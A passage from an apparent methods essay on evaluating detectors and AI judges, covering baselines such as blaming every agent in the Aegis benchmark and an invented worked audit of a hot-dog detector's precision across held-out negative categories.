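| Made by the agents themselves | 55 | 20.0% | 54.5% |
| All | 163 | 50.3% | 50.3% |

A developer debugging real agents will see only the second kind of failure, on which GPT-4.1 did far better. The two kinds also come from different tasks, which may explain part of the gap.

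The choice of measure can have the same effect. In another benchmark, Aegis, the judge has to name all the faulty agents in a conversation. Blaming every agent scored an F1 of 49.2%, and GPT-4.1 scored 50.0%. But blaming every agent identified exactly the right set in only 1.5% of the conversations, compared with 20.7% for GPT-4.1. Constant answers such as "everyone", "none" and "always the last" are easy to score and worth including in any report.

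For each category of negative, testers should give the number tested, the number accepted and the category's estimated share in use. The number tested matters because a small sample supports only weak conclusions. If a detector accepts none of the 30 photographs in a category, its true acceptance rate for that category could still be almost 10%.

### A small audit

Suppose the lunch app's developers have retrained their hot-dog detector and want to claim that at least 80% of the photographs it flags in ordinary use show hot dogs. The numbers in this example are invented.

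The developers sort 600 random negatives from users' photographs into 45 categories. Twelve of these categories occur only once, so about 2% of negatives probably belong to categories not on the list. The developers then draw 20 of the 45 categories at random and keep them out of training.

Next, the developers train a blind baseline on the test photographs with the food blacked out, and it reaches an AUROC of 0.91 on new ones. The trays and tables are evidently enough to identify most hot dogs. The developers then photograph hot dogs, burgers and pizzas in red trays and on white plates in equal numbers, all with the same phones. On this matched set, the baseline's AUROC falls to 0.54.

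To find out whether the detector itself relies on trays, they photograph 100 burgers twice, once in a red tray and once on a white plate. The detector accepts 3 in trays and 2 on plates, so the tray makes little difference. They then measure the error rates on a larger random sample of users' photographs:

| Negatives | Share in use | Tested | Accepted | False alarms per 10,000 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
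| Pizzas and salads | 70% | 700 | 7 | 63 |
| Burgers | 12% | 300 | 9 | 32 |
| Filled rolls (held back) | 3% | 200 | 60 | 81 |
| Other listed categories | 13% | 400 | 8 | 23 |
| Categories not on the list | 2% | 0 | unknown | 0 to 180 |

Of every 10,000 photographs, 1,000 show a hot dog, and the detector accepts 940 of those (94%). It also wrongly accepts about 200 photographs from the listed negative categories, so its precision is 940/1,140, or 82%. If it also accepted every photograph from the unlisted categories, about 180 more, its precision would be 940/1,320, or 71%.

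To reach 80% precision, the detector can raise at most 235 false alarms. That leaves 35 for the unlisted categories, an acceptance rate of about 19%. The developers have no evidence that the rate is that low, and the detector accepted 30% of the filled rolls, a category it had never seen in training. They therefore cannot claim 80% precision, but they can report an estimate of 71% to 82%, with a further margin for sample size.

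Filled rolls cause about 40% of the known false alarms, so the obvious fix is to train the classifier on them. The developers would then need to hold back new categories for the next audit.
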